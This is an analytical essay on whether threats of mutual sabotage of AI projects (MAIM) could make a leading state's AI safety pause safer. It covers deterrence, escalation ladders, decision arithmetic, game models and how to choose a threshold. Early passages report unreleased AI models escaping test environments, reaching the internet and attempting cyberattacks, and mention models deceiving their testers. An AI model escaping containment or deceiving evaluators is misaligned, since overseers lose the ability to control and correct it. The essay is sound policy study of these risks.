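# Would threats of mutual sabotage make it safer for a state to pause AI development?

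## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a way that states competing in AI might restrain each other. Each state threatens to sabotage any rival project that amounts to a bid for dominance through AI, and each holds back from making such a bid because it expects sabotage. Sabotage here covers every deliberate disruption of a rival's AI project, from covert interference to missile strikes on datacenters, the buildings full of specialised chips where companies train and run AI models. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

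The proposal bears on a problem that any state with a lead in AI may face. This state, the leader, has resolved not to develop AI past a set point, a safety gate, until its newest system passes certain tests. The system fails, perhaps because it deceives its testers or because nobody can show that it will stay under human control. The careful course is a safety pause, in which the leader stops developing AI beyond that point until it meets its own safety conditions. But a rival state is only months behind, and the leader's failed tests do not slow it down. If the repairs take a year, the rival may reach the same point, run weaker tests or none, and carry on. The leader would then have given up its lead and still face the danger it paused to avoid. A government that foresees this may well decide not to pause.

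*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development at the frontier by early October 2026. The calls followed incidents in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments inside AI companies, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. Goldstein and Salib also expect China to refuse any deal that would keep it permanently in second place. A leading state that cannot get a deal might threaten to sabotage its rival's AI project instead. If the rival expects to lose the project once it passes a certain threshold, the leader can perhaps wait safely.

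### Deterrence, assurance and preventive attack

Deterrence tries to preserve the status quo by holding coercive means in reserve to convince an adversary not to do something. McCallion (2025), in *Grand Strategy*, an explainer for the think tank Defense Priorities, distinguishes it from compellence, which tries to change the status quo by using a threat to make the adversary act, for instance to shut down work it has already begun.

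A state can deter an act by denial, which means making the act likely to fail, or by punishment, which means threatening further harm so that even success would not be worthwhile. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that argues for halting the most advanced AI development, gives the examples of arming an ally to resist an invasion, which is denial, and threatening the invader with economic sanctions, which is punishment. In the case of AI, a cyberattack that ruins the training of a rival's model is denial, while an attack on ports or factories unrelated to AI is punishment. Strategists often regard denial as more stable and less likely to escalate, but MIRI notes that it may not deter a determined state unless it makes failure almost certain.

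Threats also need to come with assurance, a credible promise that the other side will not be harmed or lose out if it complies. Hawkish politicians tend to forget this. McCallion takes the point from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that "One more step and I'll shoot" works only if the listener also understands that he will not be shot if he stops. Someone who expects to be shot either way has good reason to grab for the gun. Before holding back, a rival in AI would want to know that the leader will then leave its datacenters alone and will not use the time to get further ahead.

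The last term, preventive attack, means an attack made to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. Military writers contrast it with preemption, which means striking first at an enemy whose own attack has begun or is plainly imminent. Israel's strike on Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai in 1967 is the textbook case of preemption, and its bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive. States have long accepted preemption as self-defence but have been much less willing to accept prevention. By these definitions, the sabotage in MAIM is mostly preventive, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call it preemption in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the proposal. They argue that other states would see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence, so a bid for it could itself count as an act of war. Few governments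 hold that view today, and Hendrycks and Khoja accept that norms would have to shift.

### From an enforced moratorium to mutual sabotage

The idea of stopping AI projects by force reached a wide public in March 2023. An open letter had called on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, declined to sign and explained why in TIME. He expected that building a superhumanly intelligent AI under the conditions of the time would kill everyone on Earth, and he thought solving the safety problem could take decades.

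So he asked for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every such chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a system. They would lower the cap over the years as better algorithms got more out of the same hardware. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, he wanted the members to be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

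Many readers took this for a call to use nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky denied it in notes he added over the next two days, and said that the taboo on using them first still made sense to him. He had meant conventional strikes, carried out even against a nuclear power that threatened to retaliate. He also wanted the allied states to announce well in advance what would make them use force, because he blamed a lack of such clarity for both world wars. He conceded that it would be extraordinary for a treaty to bind states that had not signed it, offered Osirak as a precedent, and did not expect anyone to adopt his proposal.

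Like Yudkowsky's proposal, MAIM relies on a willingness to use force, but it does not start with a treaty. Yudkowsky's coalition first agrees to stop its own work and then imposes the same limit on outsiders. *Superintelligence Strategy* requires no initial agreement, because each state blocks the other's most dangerous projects out of self-interest. Yudkowsky thought it made no difference who built the system, because everyone would die. Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about everyone dying, but they worry too that a state could build superintelligence, keep it under control and use it against everyone else. MIRI points out that both schemes assume AI progress passes through some stage that outsiders can see and interrupt in time.

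MIRI itself still favors a treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement that would halt dangerous advances and leave people free to use today's safe applications. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, considers several possible futures, including one in which threats of sabotage keep AI development in check. It concludes that all of them appear to carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, except the one in which states build the means to switch AI development off and then halt it.

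### The argument of *Superintelligence Strategy*

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They think the most likely route to it is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all AI research and each generation builds the next. Hendrycks gave rough figures for this in a podcast by Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025). He estimated that OpenAI had about 200 researchers, and said that once an AI could do their work well, a company could run 100,000 copies of it around the clock, each at 100 times human speed. This process might turn a small early lead into an enormous one.

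The next step in the argument is that a state that builds superintelligence endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of it. If it keeps control, it could develop weapons faster than anyone could counter them, such as an effective missile defence or sensors that find nuclear submarines in the open ocean. Its rivals could then no longer count on their nuclear arsenals to protect them, and a promise of peaceful intentions would do little to reassure them. If it loses control, the system endangers every state, including the one that built it. The rivals therefore do not need to work out which case is more likely before they object.

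The next step is a prediction. States that see the dilemma will not sit still, and will threaten or carry out preventive sabotage against the project. They can do so, the paper continues, because AI projects are easy to disrupt. Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of chips in huge, hot buildings that are hard to hide and harder to bury. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground datacenter takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and a rival could interfere throughout the construction. Security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. (Critics, MIRI among them, doubt that any of this adds up to more than a delay.)

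If the earlier steps hold, a state would expect to lose its project before completion and so have little reason to begin it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* (2025) suggests that the threat of intervention alone could be enough to deter a state. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and call MAIM the default condition among AI powers, one that states will find themselves in once they understand their position, with or without a treaty. They deny advocating attacks and argue that the incentive to attack already exists and that governments should manage it.

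The proposal's least supported step is its prediction of how states will behave. Hendrycks said in March 2025 that China was not yet discussing anything of the kind, and that he was describing where the world might be later, once more decision makers took fast AI progress seriously. MIRI asks why, apart from export controls, nobody has yet observed states threatening or sabotaging each other's AI progress. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether one country could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could stretch a gap of months into an unbridgeable one. They add that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's technology and prepare to disrupt it. That is fair, but a state could make those preparations and still be far from ordering an attack.

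### The escalation ladder

Between doing nothing and bombing a datacenter lie a number of intermediate steps, and the paper arranges them as an escalation ladder, an ordered list of hostile acts from mild to severe. It has five rungs:

1. Espionage. Intelligence agencies find out what the rival is building and how far along it is. Nothing breaks at this stage, but every later rung depends on what they learn.
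2. Covert sabotage. Insiders or hackers quietly degrade the work, so that the finished model disappoints its builders. The paper's precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme.
3. Overt cyberattacks. The attacker disrupts a datacenter's cooling or the power plant nearby and makes no attempt to hide the damage.
4. Kinetic attacks, meaning physical strikes on datacenters. Hendrycks and colleagues think these are probably unnecessary, given what the lower rungs can do.
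5. Broader hostilities. The attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, or begins to climb the military ladders that already exist between the two states.

The first four rungs serve deterrence by denial because they target only the project. MIRI observes that the fifth is deterrence by punishment. This matters to supporters of MAIM because denial is the steadier kind of deterrence, and if the first four rungs cannot reliably stop a project, the threat has to depend on the fifth.

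An escalation ladder gives the target several chances to back down, and it lets an attacker who does not know what will work try milder measures first. Hendrycks and Khoja also see early, limited sabotage as a way to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line when talks have failed to settle what each side will tolerate. It is disputed whether two nuclear powers could exchange such signals without escalating further than either intended.

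### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues do not think MAIM is safe by default, because it leaves frightened states guessing at each other's progress. They propose a set of measures to make it safer, most of which have Cold War precedents.

The first is to make the escalation ladder common knowledge. If both governments know the rungs and know that the other is ready to use them, neither should mistake a cyberattack on a datacenter for the start of a general war. Building datacenters in remote places serves the same purpose. Just as nuclear planners came to prefer aiming at military bases over cities, Hendrycks wants datacenters and their power plants built far from where people live, so that an attack on the electricity supply shuts down a project without blacking out a city.

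The paper also advises each side to leave its AI projects open to sabotage, which runs against ordinary military sense. Its reasoning is that a state that buries its datacenters or seals off its laboratories looks to its rival as if it is preparing to do what the threats are meant to deter, protected from attack, and the rival may decide to strike while it still can. Hendrycks thinks states would give up less by staying exposed than it seems, since security good enough to keep out a superpower would take many years to build and would slow a company down badly in the meantime. It is still a lot to ask of the leading state, whose project is the more valuable one to steal from.

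A state that can threaten sabotage can also use the threat to demand inspections, so it no longer has to rely on spies alone to tell a bid for dominance from a datacenter that answers customers' questions. The model is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. Inspectors would see commercial and military secrets, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest giving part of the job to AI systems, which could examine the code on site and report only whether the facility keeps to the agreed limits. They also propose off-switches that states would hold jointly, which could halt a project without an attack. Rival powers use neither tool with each other now, and both tools require more cooperation than the basic form of MAIM.

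The proposal depends on a threshold, a development that would trigger sabotage if a rival reached it. The paper's main candidate is the intelligence recursion. MIRI objects that this comes too late and is too hard to see from outside. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threshold can start out vague and become clearer as states talk. They compare it to the threshold for nuclear retaliation, since nobody knows exactly how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out.

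### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Mutual assured destruction rests on the threat of retaliation. Each side has a second-strike capability, meaning that it can survive a surprise nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. The threatened strike is purely a punishment, which a state carries out only after the other side has attacked.

MAIM has to work before a rival has superintelligence, because after that the rival may be able to disarm the state making the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme rather than with the Cold War standoff. They complain, with some justification, that critics keep testing it against the requirements of a retaliatory system, such as knowing who attacked. They argue that sabotage can deter without this, since a government that expects to lose its project will hesitate whether or not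 it could identify the culprit. This argument is in tension with their idea of using early sabotage as a message, which helps only if the target can tell who sent it and why.

A government that practises MAIM has to act early, on a judgement about where someone else's research is heading, and that judgement may be wrong. A government under nuclear attack at least knows that something has happened. MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in how protection affects stability. Submarines and buried silos steady the nuclear balance because they guarantee that each side can hit back, but protecting the dangerous project under MAIM would end the balance, which lasts only as long as the project stays exposed to sabotage.

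The two also differ in how long they have to last. Nuclear deterrence has held for generations, while Hendrycks and colleagues write that their standoff is "not meant to persist for decades". Hendrycks and Khoja speak of "some years", until states can move to an arrangement that relies on agreed ways of verifying that each side keeps to its limits, such as inspections or chip monitoring. Hendrycks imagines that states might eventually allow work on superintelligence to go ahead under conditions most of them could accept, with several countries involved and the benefits clearly shared.

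### What the proposal says about pauses

*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects the usual proposal for a pause, a voluntary moratorium in which states stop either immediately or when tests reveal a hazardous capability. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that armed forces want many of those same capabilities, especially hacking, so a failed safety test in one country will not persuade another to hold back. A treaty would not help without verification, since each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too. When they compare strategies by how much control each would impose, they place pausing AI at the high-control end and choose a different strategy. Hendrycks also does not expect companies to stop voluntarily, and would prefer the competition to move into robotics, drones and chips.

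Hendrycks and Khoja's objection to a voluntary halt is about enforcement. They write that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept one without a robust mechanism to detect and deny violations, and they describe MAIM's tools as scaffolding for agreements that states could enforce. Someone who wants a pause could therefore ask whether the same threats would hold a rival back while the leader pauses.

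Using MAIM to make a pause safer would go beyond its original aim, which is to stop either side from making a bid for dominance. Under the paper's proposal, both sides may develop AI as fast as they like up to a threshold that neither may cross. A leader that pauses for safety stops at a point determined by its own tests, which may be well short of an intelligence recursion. The rival could then catch up and keep advancing past that point for months without doing anything that would trigger sabotage under MAIM as published.

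## What the threat must do for a leader who pauses

A threat of sabotage could help a pausing leader in three ways. The rival might stop at the threshold because it expects to lose its project if it goes further. If it crosses anyway, sabotage might delay it long enough for the leader to finish its safety work first. By pausing, the leader might also give the rival less reason to attack the leader's own project. A threat can achieve any of these without the others, so an adviser needs to know which the leader is counting on.

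None of them keeps the rival from catching up as far as the threshold.

### Delay, and a reprieve for the leader

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat would be useful even against a rival determined to race. The rival would have to divert money and effort from research to protecting its project. If the threat applies only to the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion, the rival may also turn to safer ones. This claim is more modest and more plausible than the claim that the threat would stop the rival.

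For a leader on a safety pause, though, the length of the delay matters a great deal. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, counts sabotage as successful if it delays AI development by at least six months. That would cover the second half of a one-year pause, but little of a five-year one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that deterrence could stop progress permanently, because algorithms and chips would keep improving whatever happened to the datacenters. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches people at most or all cognitive tasks.) Developers could eventually pass the old frontier without very large clusters, so the threat suits a pause of limited length.

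A pause may also protect the leader from sabotage. Under MAIM, the leader is the likelier target because its project is more advanced, but a rival has little reason to attack a project that has stopped short of the threshold. Delaney points out that a government could even yield to threats without appearing to, by saying it slowed down because of its own safety concerns.

But the rival will also notice that the leader still has its chips, its researchers and the model that failed its tests. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of AI pauses, Gan (2026) assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during a pause. After a year, the leader would have four times as much computing power and, on Gan's figures, could restart its research at twice the old pace. A suspicious rival will therefore see the intact project as an option to restart suddenly.

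### A pause of twelve months

If a leader pauses for twelve months and a rival six months behind keeps up its pace, the rival reaches the leader's stopping point after six months. When the leader restarts, the rival is six months' work ahead.

Now suppose a threat of sabotage always deters the rival from crossing the threshold, which lies three months' work past the safety gate. The rival reaches the threshold at month 9 and waits. When the leader resumes work from the gate at month 12, it is three months behind a rival it used to lead by six, even though the rival never crossed the threshold and nobody had to sabotage anything.

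The leader would do better to put the threshold at the gate itself. Then the rival would stop at month 6, and the two sides would be level when the leader restarts. If the rival crossed anyway, sabotage would have to delay it for six months. To keep its whole lead, the leader would have to make the rival stop the day the leader pauses. That would be compellence, which strategists generally think is harder than deterrence.

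The rival may slow down when the leader pauses, because followers learn a good deal from leaders. In Gan's main example, the rival at first gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. Once the leader halts, the rival has less and less left to copy and takes twelve months to close a six-month gap, so a one-year pause would use up the whole lead. The twelve months is an assumption that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses to fit the model. If the rival has as much computing power as the leader, the model's catch-up time falls to 4.4 months, which leaves the rival more than seven months of a one-year pause to pull ahead. A government deciding how long it can pause should therefore consider how many chips its rival has as well as how far behind the rival's models are.

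The year would be valuable because, in the same model, a year of ordinary safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage of development to about 36 percent of what it would have been. But Gan assumes that the rival learns about safety half as fast, and finds that some domestic safety rules backfire if the rival keeps racing. For example, a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one, because it slows the leader late in development, when systems are very capable and the rival can catch up.

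### The rival's decision

A rival that has reached the threshold can cross it or hold back. Four quantities describe the choice:

- W is what the rival gains by crossing successfully.
- S is what holding back is worth to it.
- C is what it loses if the leader stops it.
- q is the chance that the leader detects the crossing and stops it.

If the rival crosses, it gains W with probability 1 − q and loses C with probability q, so crossing is worth (1 − q)W − qC on average. The rival holds back if S is at least that much, which works out as:

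q ≥ (W − S) / (W + C)

Nobody can measure these quantities, so the figures here are illustrative. If W is 100, S is 20 and C is 10, the rival holds back only if q is at least about 0.73.

To stop the rival, the leader has to detect the crossing, decide to attack and disable the project. Each step is uncertain, because a rival can hide its progress, a government may shrink from escalation and a damaged project can recover. If the leader has a 0.7 chance of detecting the crossing, a 0.6 chance of then attacking and a 0.6 chance that the attack works, the chance of stopping the rival, q, is only about 0.25. Crossing is then worth about 72 to the rival, far more than the 20 it gets from holding back. For q to reach 0.73, the leader would need about a 0.9 chance of success at each step.

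If the leader cannot improve those odds, it could threaten a heavier loss. With q at 0.25, C would have to rise from 10 to about 217, more than twice the value of winning. An attack on the project alone could hardly inflict a loss that large, so the leader would have to rely on deterrence by punishment. A smaller prize makes the leader's task much easier. If W is 25, the rival holds back once q reaches 0.14, so the same threat, with q at 0.25, is enough.

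| Case | W | S | C | Lowest q at which the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 100 | 20 | 10 | 0.73 |
| Heavier loss | 100 | 20 | 217 | 0.25 |
| Smaller prize | 25 | 20 | 10 | 0.14 |
| Lower threshold | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Rival thinks the pause is fake | 100 | −50 | 10 | 1.36 (impossible) |

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, have objected that a state that halts loses essentially as much as one that is sabotaged, since it loses its program either way. In terms of the rule, this is the case where S equals −C, and the rival then holds back only if the leader is certain to stop its program. Hendrycks and Khoja quote the objection and reply that the threat can be useful even if it does not deter.

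A high threshold weakens this objection, because a rival that holds back keeps everything it has built below the line. But the timeline showed that the leader has good reason to want a low threshold, which asks more of the rival and so requires a stronger threat. If the leader lowers the threshold to its own safety gate, and S drops from 20 to 0 as a result, the required q rises from 0.73 to 0.91.

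The rule also assumes that a project stays stopped after an attack. Suppose the rival expects to rebuild and still end up with something worth 40. It then has no reason to settle for 20, even if the attack is certain. Sabotage might still give the leader the months it needs, but only if the leader carries it out.

### How much the rival could gain

The result depends heavily on W, and experts disagree about how large W is. Hendrycks and Khoja think it is enormous, because sole access to superintelligence might let a state escape nuclear deterrence.

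The loser might then have no way to retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats this as the main difference from a nuclear standoff, where a credible second strike makes waiting safe.

The political scientist James Fearon disagrees about nuclear deterrence in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He argues that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To take away that ability, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that completely disarms its enemy or a nearly perfect defence.

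A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, nobody could rehearse them against the real target, and the other side could add decoys. Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate the odds of success. A perfect defence looks even harder, because the attacker can vary the paths of its missiles, overwhelm the defence with decoys or deliver warheads by other means.

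North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its minimal nuclear arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. Fearon concludes that even huge economic growth from AI would not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival, but he allows that AI could help a state seize territory that its opponent considers marginal. An AI that crippled an enemy's command systems while protecting its own side's could also be a great advantage in conventional war, at least for a while.

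In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney give other reasons to expect a smaller prize. They estimate that the American lead over China was only about six months in 2025, and they say a country that falls behind could steal a model by copying its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 would keep out a well-resourced state.

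Theft could hurt or help a leader who pauses. The rival may steal the model that failed its safety tests and immediately catch up to the point where the leader stopped. But the leader could also steal whatever the rival builds beyond that point, which gives the rival less to gain by going further.

Hendrycks and Khoja warn that accelerating research might widen a lead of a few months, and Gan's example illustrates by how much. It covers eighteen months of development, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the second half of the progress takes only the last three months. A rival six months behind at the start trails by about 6 percent of the total progress. If it were still six months behind when the leader finished, it would not yet be halfway. The example assumes that research accelerates, so it shows that a short lag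 could matter but not that it will.

Fearon's case seems strong for the first months after a breakthrough, before armies and factories have turned ideas into weapons. It is less reliable as a guide to what governments will believe, and the W in the rule is whatever the rival's government believes it to be. Karl Mueller makes a similar point in the same collection, arguing that fear of a rival gaining a disarming first strike could provoke an attack even if no such strike is possible. Delaney counts the durability of nuclear deterrence as a reason for doubt, yet still gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence. A government with that expectation would probably put a high value on winning.

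The threat is least likely to work when W is large, which is when the leader needs it most. When W is small, an unreliable threat may be enough, but the leader also has less to fear from being second.

A rival that fears losing control of its own system is an important exception. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes, based on expert surveys, that racing to superintelligence carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If a rival believed this and rated catastrophe at −400, on a scale where winning is 100, it would value reaching superintelligence at only 25, so a weak threat would deter it. A catastrophe would also reach the leader, so it would still have reason to fear the rival's system. Fearon's argument does not help here, since he says he has no considered views on AI systems that are themselves a threat to security. Evidence that the danger is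 real, if the rival accepts it, could therefore do more to protect a pause than a better plan for sabotage.

### Two game models from RAND

The decision rule takes the leader's behaviour as given. In practice each government has to guess what the other will do, and two RAND publications model this as a game between two countries.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating at the expense of safety. They choose once, at the same time, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country reduces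 both countries' payoffs by c, to represent the added risk of catastrophe.

If the other country keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but subtracts c from its payoff. If that gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable. With illustrative values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.3 for x, the threshold is c = 16.

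Even in the coordination game, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will incur c whether or not it is careful, so it may as well try to win. The model doesn't include sabotage, but a threat of it could plausibly help by reducing the advantage of speed. If a country expected sabotage to cancel out its head start, x would rise to one half and the reward for accelerating would disappear.

In a second version, the countries choose again each round until one of them develops AGI, and they collect smaller returns along the way. Caution is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and if careful development brings good returns in the meantime. It presumably becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets close, which is also when a leader is most likely to fail at a safety gate. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge the simplifying assumptions that the two countries are identical,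 share the same view of the risks and know each other's payoffs. The model also doesn't let either country pause, since even the baseline country is still building AGI.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China can sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in equilibrium both countries adopt a policy of sabotage. Root then finds that sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes each make the rivalry worse. Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can help, so its effect evidently depends on how the modeller sets up the game. When Root adds accumulating risks to both countries from misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems, the two could again have reason to cooperate.

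In Root's first game, both countries simply sabotage each other, whereas under MAIM sabotage is supposed to punish a country for crossing a threshold. Each country in the game chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, so it cannot make its sabotage depend on the other's restraint. The game is still a useful warning to a leader who hopes that pausing will protect their project from sabotage. If a rival gains by damaging the project regardless of what the leader does, it will not stop because the project is on hold.

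Roussel and colleagues include a capability gap in their model, whereas neither RAND model has a leader and a follower. Each state races or pauses, and the model produces four kinds of outcome, depending on the gap, the winner's advantage and the cost of losing control. The pausing leader's problem is the outcome they call "Subversion", in which the frontrunner fears a catastrophe and pauses, while the laggard sees a small chance to overtake and races. They also find that a smaller winner's advantage makes a mutual pause easier to sustain, which agrees with the decision rule.

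### Why the rival has to believe in the pause

Suppose the rival decides that the leader is continuing in secret or will restart as soon as the rival relaxes. Holding back would then mean losing the race, and S might fall to −50. The required q becomes 150/110, or about 1.36, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. Even a leader sure to detect and destroy the project could not deter this rival, because the rival would rather lose the project (−10) than wait (−50). The leader could threaten a loss greater than 50, but a bigger threat would also make it look more bent on domination, which would lower S further. The leader therefore has to assure the rival that the pause is real.

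A leader that pauses will find it hard to reassure its rival, partly because its project is still intact and could be restarted. The leader could make a restart slow, for instance by taking chips out of service. But this would also weaken its response if it caught the rival cheating, because that response would be a quick restart. In Gan's model of a mutual pause, this response is part of what holds the agreement together.

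Deterring a secret advance may also get harder as the pause goes on, even if nobody cheats. In Gan's example, both sides keep adding chips, so the follower could close the original gap in 12 months at the start of the pause but in only 5.74 months after two years. Each side then has less time to react to a secret advance and needs more monitoring to deter one. After 18.9 months, the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. These figures depend on assumed payoffs, so the trend is more informative than the exact numbers. It is easier to be confident that deterrence would last through a one-year pause than through the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan.

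Promises about what happens after the pause are even weaker. Delaney notes that a state's earlier promises could do little to bind it once it dominates everyone else, because the usual international pressures would no longer apply. The United States could write rules into its AI systems that forbid them to help overthrow foreign governments and require them to block any successor without that safeguard, but Delaney suspects it would be reluctant to accept such tight limits. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum essay, concludes that once both sides take the risk of losing control of AI seriously enough, the hard part of an agreement is verification and assurance.

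The decision rule gives a rough idea of how much assurance the leader must offer when the threat is weak. With W at 100, C at 10 and q at 0.25, the rival would hold back if S were about 72, so the leader would have to make waiting nearly three quarters as attractive to the rival as winning. If better monitoring and preparation raised q to 0.5, an S of 45 would be enough.

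## Choosing a threshold and seeing when a rival crosses it

To stop a rival, the leader first has to notice that the rival has crossed the threshold, and its chance of noticing depends heavily on what the threshold is. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique of MAIM, sets three conditions for a usable threshold. A state must be unable to reach the forbidden outcome without crossing it, and the state making the threat must be able to monitor it and say clearly where it is. A pausing leader also needs enough time between the crossing and the danger to confirm the crossing, choose a response and carry it out.

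### Four candidates

*Superintelligence Strategy* favours an intelligence recursion as the threshold. Its appendix also lists critical capabilities that tests might detect, such as expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattacks. Another candidate is training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. MIRI would set the threshold earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in datacenters.

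| Threshold | Could the rival reach the danger without crossing it? | Can outsiders see a crossing? | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence recursion | Yes, if AI greatly speeds up research that people still direct | Poorly | Days to years, depending on the forecaster |
| Scores on dangerous-capability tests | Yes, through gains made after the test | Only if they can test unreleased models | Hard to predict |
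| Training compute | Yes, through better algorithms and gains after training | Partly: they can see the datacenter but not its use | Probably months, and less as algorithms improve |
| Concentration of advanced chips | With difficulty, by spreading the work over many sites | Fairly well | Longest, possibly years |

Hendrycks and Khoja do not count today's practice, in which AI assists human researchers, as a recursion, so under this threshold the rival can sell chatbots, train larger models and let AI write its code without risking sabotage. But MIRI points out that by the time a recursion begins, the rival has only a short way to go from acceptable uses, such as AI that writes software on its own, to something like a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal.

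A leader that paused because its own model failed a test could set the rival's threshold at the same score. That would put the threshold at the safety gate, where it helps the leader most, but the leader cannot test a model that the rival has not released. MIRI adds that developers cannot forecast how good their next model will be at tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, and that a model's abilities can grow considerably after training. Developers may train it further on particular tasks, or add software that lets it use tools and work for longer.

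AI abilities also tend to improve together. A company that trains an AI to program better will probably make it better at AI research as well, so the AI can easily advance beyond what a narrow test measures. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A rival that wanted to avoid sabotage could also skip the test or keep the result secret.

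Training compute can at least be measured as a number. A government that knows roughly how many chips a rival has, and how long they ran, can estimate the most compute it could have used. But a fixed cap allows more capable models every year as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result each year (an illustrative rate), after three years a developer could achieve under the cap what once took eight times as much compute. Yudkowsky's proposed moratorium would lower the cap over time to offset this. A leader relying on threats would have to announce a new threshold each time and convince the rival that it would enforce it.

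A ceiling on training compute is also poorly suited to catching a recursion, in which AI systems do AI research, because running 100,000 copies of an AI researcher takes many chips but is not a training run. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier pace. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. Someone who watched only training compute would probably have missed the change.

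Large datacenters are the most visible part of an AI project because they take a long time to build and use enormous amounts of power. A limit on how many chips a state may gather in one place would therefore give the leader the most warning. Wildeford and Delaney note that developers may learn to spread training over many sites, which would weaken this limit more than a limit on chip manufacture.

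The bigger problem is how much the rival would lose under such a limit. MIRI accepts that it would delay some of AI's other benefits, and says the aim is to forestall advanced AI development altogether. If the rival already has datacenters large enough for frontier work, it would have to dismantle some of them, so the leader would again be attempting compellence. The rival would surely ask the leader to do the same with its own chips.

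The threshold that is easiest to see a rival cross is also the one that makes the rival give up the most. In the decision rule, a lower threshold reduces S, the value of holding back, and so raises the chance of stopping the rival that the leader needs. That chance was already 0.91 with S at zero. Lowering the threshold to where the leader can see a crossing therefore improves detection, but also increases how reliable detection has to be.

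### Progress in small steps

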